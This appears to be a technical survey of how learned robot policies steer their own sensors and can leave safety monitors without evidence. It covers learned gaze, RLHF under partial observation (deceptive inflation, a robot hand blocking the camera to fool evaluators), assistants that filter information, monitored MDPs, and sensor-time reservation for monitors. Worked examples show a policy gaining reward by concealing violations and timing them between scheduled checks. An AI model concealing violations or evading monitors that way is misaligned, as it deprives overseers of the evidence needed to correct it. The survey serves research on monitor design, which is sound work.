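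LEAP avoids the problem by giving the policy maps instead of images. Fixed geometry projects each depth image onto two overhead grids centred on the robot, a fine one 3.2 metres across and a coarse one 19.2 metres across. The same patch of ground has the same encoding from any viewpoint, so turning the camera only changes which cells fill in. Each cell holds an estimated height, its uncertainty, the number of measurements, the number of goal sightings and a trace of where the robot has walked. The evidence fades with a half-life of about one second in the fine map and about seven in the coarse one, so the robot has to keep looking at the ground it is about to cross.

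The researchers compared four policies with the same network design: one with a fixed, level camera, one whose camera swept through a preset pattern, one that learned to control its camera, and one that also received true maps of the terrain and the goal. They trained each policy five times, and each figure for a single terrain comes from 2,000 episodes on layouts not used in training.

| Terrain | Fixed camera | Scripted sweep | Learned gaze (LEAP) | True maps |
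|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 5.8% | 68.4% | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| Crests | 2.5% | 79.1% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| Pillars | 97.7% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Bridges | 36.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Decoys | 29.9% | 62.6% | 89.5% | 95.3% |
| Mean success | 34.5% | 74.2% | 92.7% | 97.3% |

The fixed camera almost always failed on the crests and islands, where the crossings lie below its view. Among the pillars, where the obstacles stand at eye level, it nearly matched the learned camera. The sweeping camera covered far more directions but often pointed the wrong way, for example away from a bridge while the robot was crossing it. It did worse than the fixed camera among the pillars because it kept turning away from obstacles that a level view would have shown.

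The learned camera pointed mostly forward and down, toward the ground the robot was about to travel over, and captured crossings and pits that a fixed camera missed. This result is strong evidence that learned gaze is beneficial. A collision monitor that shared this camera would probably get better evidence about hazards on the route than one that used a fixed camera.

The learned habits also reflect the training conditions. When test episodes began close to the goal, 7.7 percent ran out of time, compared with 0.3 percent from the usual distant start. A nearby marker can require a steep upward look, which the policy had rarely practised. The robot fell about equally often in both cases, so it was still watching the ground well enough and had trouble only with the unfamiliar view.

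### What happens when the policy no longer needs the camera

The true-map policy had the highest success rate, but its camera was useless. The policy controlled the camera in the same way as the LEAP policy, with the same limits and reward. In test episodes on new terrain, the camera drifted into a corner of its mechanical range and stayed there, panned 85 degrees to one side, with the path straight ahead outside the frame.

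The policy had no incentive to look around, since the true maps made V zero in every direction, and the reward gave it no incentive to hide anything. The camera probably ended up at the limit because the policy sets how fast the camera rotates. Without a reward to correct it, even a small constant output will turn the camera until it reaches the stop.

If a safety monitor had depended on that camera, the most successful of the four policies would probably have left it with the least evidence about the path ahead. Gökbakan and colleagues did not test a safety monitor, so this is an inference. The same could happen to a lesser degree whenever a policy gets another source of information, such as a laser scanner, a stored map or reports from other robots. Each would make the camera less useful for the task, even if the monitor still relied on it.

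LEAP also has a separately trained walking controller, which does use the camera's data. The navigation policy sends it a speed and turning rate ten times a second, and the controller sets the leg joints fifty times a second. It reads the height of the nearby ground from the fine map, which holds only what the camera has covered recently. The controller gives each unobserved cell the lowest height observed elsewhere in its scan, a more pessimistic default than the level ground that the navigation policy's map starts from. It also receives true heights within a metre of the starting point, because the camera cannot see under the robot's body.

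With this controller on a full simulated robot, mean success was 92 percent for learned gaze, 79 percent for the sweep, 38 percent for the fixed camera and 94 percent for true maps. In the true-map condition, the controller got its heights directly from the simulator, so neglecting the camera did no harm. If the controller had depended on the camera, it would presumably have had to rely mostly on pessimistic guesses to walk.

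Giving a second component more information can also cause problems. In early runs, the walking controller received a wider height scan, and it slowed down or failed to follow commands near pits that the navigation policy had already accounted for. The researchers cut the scan to a narrow T-shape and left hazard avoidance to the navigation policy. The two then worked together better, but the change also removed a partly independent check.

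As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often a separate monitor detects hazards while a learned policy steers the monitor's camera. Suitable monitors exist, including one described in *RoboMonitor* (2026) that receives only the task instruction and camera images, with no access to the controller. It could work with many different robots, but what it can detect depends on what the cameras cover.

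The nearest evidence comes from tests with preset views. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) tested a safety score that a fixed vision-language model computes from images. In FormulaOne, a simulated environment, the score changed before a collision when the images came from the agent's own viewpoint, but not when they came from either of two overhead cameras. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with a top-down display, the score gave no detectable warning across 416 separate incidents. No view was informative in every environment. The viewpoint can therefore determine whether a monitor's score gives any warning, but nobody has yet shown how much detection suffers when a policy chooses the viewpoint.

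### Learned gaze in manipulation

In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) trained a robot's gaze to help its arm do a task. They put a camera on a fast motorised mount beside the arm. While people operated the arm, they recorded its movements and 360-degree video, which let them compute what the camera would have shown in any direction. One network learned to imitate the operators by predicting the arm's movements from these views. A second learned to steer the camera, and its reward was higher the closer those predictions were to the recorded movements.

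In a task that involved putting a towel in a bucket, the camera policy learned to search for the towel and then switch to the bucket, although nobody had demonstrated where to look. In a separate search test, with a direct reward for centring the target, it found a towel outside its starting view 87 percent of the time, in 1.8 seconds on average.

Its successor, *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), uses a fixed pair of cameras and simulates eye movements by cropping and warping the images, with the most detail around the point of gaze. A small network chooses the next target from a list of objects the robot handles in the task, and is again rewarded for the accuracy of the arm's predicted movements. Across seven physical tasks, success averaged 66.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for a policy that used the same two cameras without gaze control. In three of the tasks, the researchers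 also scattered distracting objects on the table. The robot made the correct first grasp in 56 of 75 of these trials, compared with 12 of 75 without gaze control. The researchers suggest that gaze helps in clutter by "literally ignoring irrelevant information."

A person's hand on the table could be irrelevant in this sense, because it is not on the list of targets and seeing it would seldom improve the predicted grasp. The fixed cameras still record the whole table, so moving the gaze doesn't affect a monitor that reads their full images, but a monitor that reads only the policy's crops may lose detail it needs. With the earlier system's motorised camera, no recording contains the missing view.

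*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes that robots move the camera to get another view when they are unsure about a grasp, as indicated by a probability near one half. This suits grasping, where a failed attempt often does little harm. It would be a poor rule for the bridge, because a robot that is 95 percent sure would never take another look, no matter how much damage a fall would do.

### Learned gaze in driving and flight

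In driving, the planned route can determine where a system looks. *GGDriver* (2026) first makes a rough plan from a coarse reading of the scene, then examines the image in detail along the planned path. In six scenes that the paper analyses, the rough plan was wrong by 2.3 to 3.4 metres and would, for example, have hit a vehicle or cut across a kerb. The detailed look corrected each plan to within half a metre of the human driver's path. *GGDriver* also acknowledges that the system reads cues away from every candidate path only coarsely. A monitor that shared the detailed views would have good evidence about the lane ahead but much less about a child on the pavement.

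In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) attribute most collisions of small drones flying learned policies in clutter to movement in directions the camera does not cover. Their training reward favours facing the direction of travel and penalises sideways movement as well as flying fast near obstacles. This made flight significantly safer among static obstacles. With moving obstacles, the results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant overall.

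Another option is to let the camera turn. Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, trained drones to fly through simulated corridors and compared fixed cameras with ones the policy could steer. Some policies also had a local map that remembered nearby obstacles after they left the view. The last row adds a reward for every new bit of space the camera covers. With 30 obstacles, the results were:

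| Policy | Reached the goal | Crashed | Share of the space observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 65.3% | 32.4% | 26.5% |
| Fixed camera with local map | 85.5% | 4.8% | 29.6% |
| Steered camera | 83.2% | 16.3% | 41.5% |
| Steered camera with local map | 95.4% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| Steered camera with local map and exploration reward | 94.3% | 2.9% | 63.4% |

Steering the camera halved the drone's crash rate without a local map and nearly halved it with one. The map reduced crashes even more, because it let the drone avoid obstacles that were no longer in view. A monitor could also benefit from such a memory, provided the camera had seen the hazard at some point. The training reward penalised unknown space within 0.4 metres of the drone as heavily as an obstacle. This is a simple way to penalise missing evidence, and it gives the policy a reason to observe the drone's immediate surroundings.

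The last two rows are the most relevant to monitoring. The exploration reward raised the share of space observed by 20 percentage points but did not improve success or reduce crashes. Gökbakan and colleagues cite this result in arguing against separate rewards for sensing, which is reasonable for a designer who cares only about the task. But the result is encouraging for a monitor responsible for something other than the drone's own route, because the task-trained policy left more than half of the space unobserved and could have observed much more of it with a success rate about one percentage point lower.

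The exploration reward is the same for looking at an empty corner as for looking at a doorway where someone might be standing, so the extra coverage may still miss what the monitor needs. More targeted alternatives include reserving some looks for the monitor, or controlling the camera separately from the policy, which *PAC-MAN* (2026) suggests for a humanoid robot that must keep a fast-moving ball in view.

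## When a policy gains from being unobserved

The policies described so far left out evidence because they didn't need it. When training penalizes violations, a policy can also score higher by leaving out evidence of them, because training can penalize only the violations that a monitor observes.

Suppose a policy gains 1 point from a violation but loses 5 if the monitor observes it. Complying yields 0. Violating with a 0.5 chance of being observed yields 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 on average. The policy can also give up 0.3 points to take a sensing action that cuts this chance to 0.1, and then violate. That yields 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.2 on average, the highest of the three.

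If each violation does 5 points of harm to the operator, whether or not anyone observes it, then counting that harm makes an open violation worth −4 and a concealed one −4.3, while complying is still worth 0. Training therefore favours the option that is worst for the operator. If a policy switched from open violations to concealed ones, the monitor would record about 10 violations per hundred runs instead of about 50, which would look like an improvement even though the policy still committed a violation in every run.

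The example also shows how easily a developer could set the penalty too low. At a detection rate of 0.5, any penalty above 2 is enough to deter an open violation, so a developer might consider 5 more than enough. But once the policy can take the sensing action, the penalty has to exceed 7. If the action cut the chance of detection to zero, no penalty would be large enough, because it would never be applied.

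A policy can learn to turn the camera away without any intention to deceive. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when higher reward tends to follow it. The policy keeps the extra point in runs where the camera happened to face elsewhere during a violation, and loses 5 in runs where the camera faced the violation. Over many runs it turns the camera away more often, even if nothing inside it represents a monitor. In the value-of-information rule, the expected penalty counts against looking, as any other drawback would. However, a policy that never tries the third option during training will settle on complying.

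### Early examples

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrated the problem early on with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, it can get the maximum reward by turning off its vision. Every image it did record would still be accurate. The designers want a clean room, but they can compute the reward only from what the robot perceives, and the robot controls its own perception.

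A real case followed in 2017, when OpenAI trained simulated robots from human judgements of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People approved of movements that looked like grasping, and the robot learned to produce them without any concept of an evaluator to fool. The video was accurate, but the evaluators couldn't judge depth well from a single viewpoint, so OpenAI added visual cues to help them.

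### Human feedback based on partial observations

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and training fits a reward function to their choices. The standard theory assumes that people observe everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed the case where people observe only part of it.

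In this model, the policy observes the full state of the world, while the human receives only some observations of each run, such as a log file. The human uses these to form a belief about what happened and estimate the run's return, meaning its total reward. When comparing two runs, the human is more likely to prefer the one with the higher estimate, and this becomes more likely as the gap between the estimates grows. Training that assumes the human observes the full state then learns these estimates as if they were the true returns. The policy ends up maximising J_obs, the average return as it appears to the human, instead of the true average return, J.

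The human can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the human's estimate exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Writing E⁺ and E⁻ for a policy's averages of these errors,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with one that is truly optimal:

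- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and so is J_obs. The policy looks better partly because the human overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower but so is J. The policy corrects the human's underestimates at the expense of real performance.

They illustrate the second failure with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps. Going through the work in detail for the whole hour informs the advisor better, but it is a worse use of the meeting because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

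Their main theorem applies when the state fully determines the observations. It compares a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation (a higher E⁺), overjustification (a lower E⁻) or both. This follows from the equation above, because the first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. In the opening example, an evaluator who mistook every unobserved violation for compliance would overestimate the concealed option by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, which is the gap between its apparent value of 0.2 and its true value of −4.3.

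Which failure occurs depends on how people interpret missing evidence. Lang and colleagues study an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. In one version, the assistant can suppress error messages, so a package missing from the log could have been skipped or could have failed to install. If the evaluator rarely suspects a hidden failure, feedback rewards suppressing the errors. In the other version, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the assistant can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who is too suspicious of silence rewards the long log. In simulations, agents switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

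Telling the learning algorithm what the human could and could not observe helps, but it cannot resolve every ambiguity about the reward function. If two reward functions give the same expected return for everything the human might observe, they produce identical feedback, so more data cannot distinguish them. In the first software example, a successful installation looks the same to the human whether or not the assistant suppressed errors along the way, so the feedback determines only an average over the two cases. A reward function that values success with suppression very highly can therefore fit the feedback as well as the true one.

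Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in four small cases where standard training had failed, and it found the truly optimal policy in three. The fourth failed because of this ambiguity. One of the three successes was also ambiguous in theory, and they attribute it to luck. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed human belief cause only small errors in the learned returns. But a developer would still have to know roughly what each evaluator believes when reading each log, which would be hard outside a toy problem.

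The discrepancy disappears if the human knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. Such a human could work out the policy's average return without watching any runs, so the policy would gain nothing by looking better than it is. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, which seems right, since a person who knew that much would have little need to monitor the system.

### When an assistant with the right goal withholds information

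In RLHF, the policy withholds evidence because it maximises how good its behaviour looks to the human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) shows that the problem partly remains even when the policy and the human have the same goal.

An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the human knows the preferences that determine the reward. In the partially observable version, each player receives its own incomplete observations, and each player's actions can affect both the world and what the other player observes. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns more reward on average.

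An assistant's action interferes with observations if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if a person who doesn't know the state of the world could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first. For example, turning a camera away from a doorway is interference if keeping it pointed there would have had the same effect and reward.

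Sharing the reward removes the incentive to hide failures in one simple case. An assistant is about to install a package on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the package works and loses 2 if it doesn't. With no log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the human declines and gets 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its errors. More generally, if the assistant has no private information, meaning that its observations could be worked out from the human's, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference.

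Private information changes this. In another example, the human asks for a list of available versions of a package and has to pick one. Only some versions are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which, but can communicate only by removing versions from the list. If one of five available versions is compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds a fifth of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the human succeeds every time. Every optimal pair in this game requires the assistant to remove something, and the human doesn't need to know this.

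If the assistant has a free and unlimited channel to the human, it can name the right version and leave the list intact. Emmons and colleagues prove that, with such a channel, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. They add that real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so a chat window may not be enough.

The other solution is to define interference over whole policies. Removing versions destroys information if the human knows only that some are missing, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible ones, the shorter list gives her information that the full list lacked. Under this definition, interference is never necessary for an optimal pair. The proof replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one and lets the human discard the extra information, so she can do at least as well as before. This extends to cooperating players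 the result that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. The proof assumes that the human adapts perfectly to the assistant.

When the human does not adapt, interference can again be useful. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that wants to learn which of two kinds of computer a human prefers, so it can later choose for her. If both available computers are the same kind, the assistant can't learn her preference from her choice. It can learn it by making one of them appear to be the other kind, which is tampering rather than evidence starvation because the display is false. If the human always picks what she likes best and has no way to state her preferences, such interference can be necessary even when judged over whole policies. It is unnecessary if she and the assistant can communicate in both directions.

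A third incentive comes from human error. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her either the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Given only the summary, the expected value of the better setting is 4.

The human chooses the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in value she perceives, so she makes more mistakes when less is at stake.

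| What the human reads | Value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual, small stakes | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full manual, large stakes | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Summary | 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The two manual rows average 3.86, so the summary does slightly better. It makes the human slightly less reliable when 7 points are at stake and much more reliable when only 1 is. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any level of this kind of noise, there is some game in which the assistant has to interfere, even if neither player has private information. The result depends on people being careless about small stakes in this way, and the paper did not test it on human subjects.

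The strength of the incentive to hide information was tested in a simulated game where a human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one that the human can see and one that only the assistant might see. The assistant can hide the human's number for some products, which steers her toward the others. Across 30,000 simulated games per setting, when the assistant had no private observations, hiding numbers only did harm. The more private observations it had, the more products it was best to hide, up to a limit, because each hidden number was also useful to the human. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products, effectively making the choice itself.

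These results add another case in which a gap in the evidence doesn't indicate evasion, since an assistant with exactly the right goals may also filter what people see. But the theorems assume the assistant has those goals, and a monitor is there in case it doesn't. A filtered list of versions that helps someone install software is useless for checking whether the filter removed the right ones. Some of the conditions that remove the need to interfere are also more practical than others. Developers can provide better channels between people and assistants, but they can seldom ensure that the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't, or that the human knows the assistant's policy exactly.

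### Rewards that exist but go unobserved

The mistake in the opening example was that training recorded an unobserved violation as no violation. A framework from 2024, the monitored Markov decision process, avoids this by separating the reward a policy earns from the reward it observes. In this literature, the "monitor" is the process that determines whether the learner observes a reward. It is called the reward channel here to distinguish it from a safety monitor.

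At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and may also take one that affects the channel, such as asking for feedback. The environment generates a reward, and the channel either passes it on or sends the marker ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent also receives a separate reward for using the channel, usually a small penalty. It aims to maximise the sum of both rewards over time, including environment rewards it does not observe. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the penalty for the spill still counts in full toward that sum.

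Using zero for ⊥ gives an algorithm the number it needs for each reward, but it also lets an agent ignore unobserved losses. In a small test grid, an agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each penalty cell it enters and loses 0.2 each time it asks for feedback. An agent that treats ⊥ as zero learns to walk through the penalty cells without asking for feedback, and to ask only as it reaches the goal. It counts its total as 0.8 points, although it has lost 10 for every penalty cell on the way. The best policy walks around those cells and never asks, which earns 1 point. Because unobserved gains also count as zero, the agent gives up 0.2 points to have its reward at the goal observed.

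Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, found a related distortion in a larger simulation. A robot in a room with eight plants gains a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet one. It can also ask for feedback, which loses it 0.2 points per step. When the researchers replaced ⊥ with zero, the robot learned to ask all the time. When they discarded the unobserved steps, it asked whenever it watered a plant. They then trained a reward model, a second network, only on observed rewards and used its predictions in place of all the rewards during training. With this method, the robot soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

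Once the reward model could predict the robot's rewards, the robot no longer needed feedback, much as LEAP's true-map policy did not need its camera. A safety monitor that relied on the same feedback would have lost its evidence.

The agent also has to observe enough rewards to train such a model, and standard exploration methods can fail at this. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent can observe what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything untried is excellent and correcting the estimate afterwards. Here, such an agent assumes that both coins are equally excellent and takes the near one without pushing the button. It observes no reward and so never corrects its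 estimate, and it keeps taking the small coin forever.

Pushing the button looks like a pure loss at every stage, so an agent that always picks the best-looking plan will never do it. Parisi and colleagues address this by setting exploration goals separately from reward. The agent occasionally seeks out the combination of state and action it has tried least, even if it incurs a penalty for observing a reward. It does this less often as it gains experience. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the optimal policy if it can keep reaching every situation, every reward is observable in some circumstances, and the channel never reports a false reward.

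### Rewards that can never be observed

The second of those conditions often fails in practice. A sensor may not cover part of a building, or a supervisor may never work nights. The agent cannot distinguish two problems that differ only in rewards the channel never shows. Whatever the agent does, its data have the same distribution in both problems, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero and the accuracy bound applies to the agent as it does to a monitor. The problem is unsolvable if no single policy is optimal for every version the agent cannot rule out.

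*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can go in three directions. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which, so no amount of experience will show whether left or up is better. The paper's solution is to seek the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy on the assumption that every reward that can never be observed has the lowest possible value. Under this policy the agent goes up and misses the treasure if there is one.

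The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know in advance which rewards are unobservable and which it has merely not observed yet. If it assumes the worst too early, it will avoid places where a little persistence would have produced an observation. If it stays hopeful, it will keep returning to places that can never produce one. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. In an "optimize" episode, the agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to the rewards it has observed. It gives every reward it has never observed the lowest possible value.
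2. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and seeks out rewards it has never observed. It favours attempts that might still succeed, according to an upper estimate of the chance that one more try will reveal the reward.

After n failed tries, that upper estimate is 1 − e^(−β/n), where a larger β makes the agent slower to give up. With β = 3, the estimate is 26 percent after 10 failures and 3 percent after 100, so the agent tries less and less often. In the practical version, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, which leaves most episodes for the task.

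Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the agent behaves almost as well as the minimax-optimal policy in all but a limited number of steps. This was the first such guarantee for these problems. The limit is inversely proportional to ρ, the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward, so a channel that works half as often can double the time the agent behaves poorly. They also show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

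In one test, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the channel never revealed. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the channel worked only 5 percent of the time for the other cells. The best earlier method started with random guesses about the penalized cells, never received data to correct them, and kept returning to those cells. The new algorithm did better in 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well in the other five. With advance knowledge of how the channel worked, it needed about 30 percent fewer steps in the 5 percent test.

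Because the method counts visits, it works only on problems small enough to list every state. For larger problems, in work first circulated in 2025, Mohammedalamen and Bowling used a neural network to extend reward estimates from observed situations to unobserved ones. In one test, the robot received feedback only in the left half of the room but learned to water plants equally well in both halves. By the strict definition, this problem is unsolvable, since the penalty for watering could have been different on the right. Extending the estimates to the right half amounts to assuming that plants there are the same as those on the left, which was true in this test.

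The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one loses the robot a point. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants. Its inputs distinguished cacti from plants, but it had never observed a reward for watering a cactus. The reward model's errors were almost zero on the observed side and over two billion times larger on the unobserved side. A developer who checked the model only against observed rewards would have concluded that it was excellent.

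To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten of these and improved the policy against either the average of the five most pessimistic or the single most pessimistic. By this point the observed half also contained cacti, and the unobserved half also contained five kinds of unfamiliar plant. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, nearly as often as the familiar plants beside it. Both cautious versions cut this to about a fifth and watered familiar plants slightly more than before. This kind of caution works only where the models disagree, so it would miss a mistake that all 500 share.

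The same choices can be applied to the opening example. Suppose that the monitor observes half of all compliant runs, and that the policy can also pay 0.3 points to raise this to 90 percent. Its average score for each option then depends on what training assumes about a run that the monitor did not observe:

| Assumption about an unobserved run | Comply | Comply and pay to be observed | Violate openly | Pay to conceal a violation |
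|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation occurred | 0 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| The cost is what a reward model predicts | 0 | −0.3 | −4 | −4.3 |
| A violation occurred | −2.5 | −0.8 | −4 | −4.3 |

An accurate reward model removes the incentive to conceal, because the policy is penalized for every violation, hidden or not, and loses another 0.3 points by hiding one. But the model has to learn from observed violations, and it can fail on unfamiliar cases, as it did with the cacti. Assuming the worst needs no such model and gives the policy a reason to be observed. But even a compliant policy then loses 0.8 points, so if it could decline the task for a score of 0, it would, unless the task earned more than 0.8 points.

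## Reserving sensor time for safety checks

Assuming the worst about unobserved runs gives a policy an incentive to be observed but doesn't ensure that the monitor gets the views it needs. A more direct remedy is to guarantee the monitor a share of the sensor's time. On the robot with one steerable camera, a scheduler outside the policy's control could give the monitor the camera for one step in every twenty, while the policy kept control of the legs. Views chosen by the policy would still count toward coverage, so the reservation sets a minimum. Probing verifiers, which independently check a software agent's environment, apply the same idea.

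The monitor can use its share of sensor time for random checks, scheduled checks, or checks that it requests when the evidence becomes suspicious. Both this choice and the size of the share affect how soon the monitor detects a new hazard.

### How the share of looks determines the delay

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Readings from some place follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another distribution afterwards. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms before it. The standard method, CuSum (short for "cumulative sum"), updates a score W after each reading x:

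W ← max(W, 0) + log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

Here f₀ is the probability density of readings before the change, f₁ is the density after it, and the logarithm is natural. A reading raises the score if it is more likely after the change than before it. Resetting negative scores to zero prevents a long period without a change from delaying a later alarm.

After the change, log(f₁/f₀) averages D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so each look adds D to the score on average. If the readings are normally distributed and the hazard shifts their mean by one standard deviation, D is 0.5.

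The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches log G, which keeps false alarms at least G steps apart on average. While nothing has changed, the ratio f₁/f₀ averages 1, so the product of the ratios from any given starting point has at most a 1 in G chance of ever reaching G.

If the monitor looks at the changed place with probability p per step, its score rises by about pD per step, and

detection delay ≈ log(G) / (pD)

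With G = 10,000 and D = 0.5, the delays are:

| Chance of a look per step (p) | Steps to detection | Time at ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.8 seconds |
| 0.5 | 37 | 3.7 seconds |
| 0.05 | 368 | 37 seconds |
| 0.005 | 3,684 | 6 minutes |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Halving p doubles the delay. The delay grows only with the logarithm of G, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens it by half. Looking less often also gives fewer chances for a false alarm, so at p = 0.05 a designer could lower the threshold and cut the delay to about 250 steps.

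In *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023) proved that when false alarms are rare, no method can do appreciably better than log(G)/D in the worst case, where D is the divergence for the most informative look available. Simulations in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) also show the effect of p. The monitor could check one location per step, and only one location changed. With 10 locations, random looks took 306 steps on average to detect the change, compared with 30 for an oracle that knew where to look. With 25 locations, random looks took 764 steps, compared with 31 for the oracle. The slowdown was almost exactly the number of locations, as the formula predicts.

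The formula works best when detection takes many looks. If one clear image of a hazard is enough, D is very large, and the delay is mostly the wait for the next look, which averages 20 steps at p = 0.05.

### Random, scheduled and requested looks

The formula gives the same delay for random looks and a fixed schedule that use the same share of sensor time, but the waits differ. With a look every 20 steps, the wait from a hazard appearing to the next look averages 10.5 steps and never exceeds 20. With a 5 percent chance of a look at each step, the wait averages 20 steps, and about one wait in twenty exceeds 58.

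A fixed schedule is therefore better for hazards that don't respond to it, such as a person stepping out of a doorway. But it can fail when the hazard is periodic. For example, a machine arm that swings across the corridor every 20 steps could be out of view at every scheduled look.

A policy trained with a penalty for observed violations could also learn the schedule and commit violations between looks. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a violation gains the policy 1 point. If random looks catch it with probability 0.05, any penalty above 20 deters it. No penalty would work if the policy could predict the schedule perfectly. Random looks lose this advantage if the policy can detect that the camera is turning and wait until the look is over.

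Letting the monitor request its own looks can do much better than either, because it can look rarely while all seems well and often once something seems wrong. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012) introduced such a method, DE-CuSum, in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*. While the score is above zero, the monitor takes every reading. When the score falls below zero, the monitor stops looking, and the score climbs back by a fixed amount per step. A reading that strongly suggests safety pushes the score further down, which makes the pause longer. A smaller climb per step makes the monitor skip more readings before a change, as *Data-Efficient Quickest Outlying Sequence Detection in Sensor Networks* (2014) explains.

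DE-CuSum did significantly better in simulations than skipping readings by coin toss. A coin toss skips readings just as often after the change as before it, whereas DE-CuSum's score tends to stay above zero after the change, so p rises to nearly 1. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that an earlier version, which assumes a known distribution for the time of the change, kept the delay within 10 percent of that with constant observation, even when observation was cut by more than half. That result is for normally distributed readings and moderate false-alarm rates.

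For a monitor with a 5 percent share before the change, and the same G and D as before, the comparison is:

| Type of look | Share after the change | Approximate delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 368 steps | Some long waits |
| Fixed schedule | 5% | 368 steps | Easy to predict |
| Requested | Close to 100% | 18 steps, plus a wait that does not grow with G | Needs the sensor on demand |

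A monitor could also use a low-power sensor between requests. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, give the example of a battery-powered vehicle with a motion sensor and a video sensor that is more accurate but uses more power. Their method uses the more accurate sensor while the score is at or above zero and the low-power one while it is below. It also limits how many readings in a row can come from the low-power sensor. They proved that the worst-case delay is at most a constant longer than if the more accurate sensor were always used, however rare false alarms have to be. In their simulations, the method detected changes sooner than switching between the sensors at random and using each half the time.

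Without the limit on consecutive readings from the weaker sensor, one reading that strongly suggested safety just before a hazard appeared could keep the better sensor off for a very long time. The proof also assumes that both sensors can detect the change and that the designers know which sensor is better. A camera pointing away from a doorway doesn't meet the first condition, since its D for the doorway is zero.

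### Why the monitor has to explore

When there are several places to check, the monitor also has to choose where to look. The best place is wherever D is largest, but that depends on where the change occurred, which is unknown. An algorithm that always follows its current best estimate can get stuck. Suppose the change could be in any of three places. Readings from place 1 can't distinguish a change in place 2 from a change in place 3, so an algorithm that keeps watching place 1 will never find either. The agent that kept taking the small coin got stuck in the same way.

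At each step, Gopalan and colleagues' method looks at a random location with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise at the location that seems most informative. With ε = 0.2, it took 112 steps to detect the change among 10 locations and 253 steps among 25. These delays were about a third of those with purely random looks, but four to eight times the oracle's.

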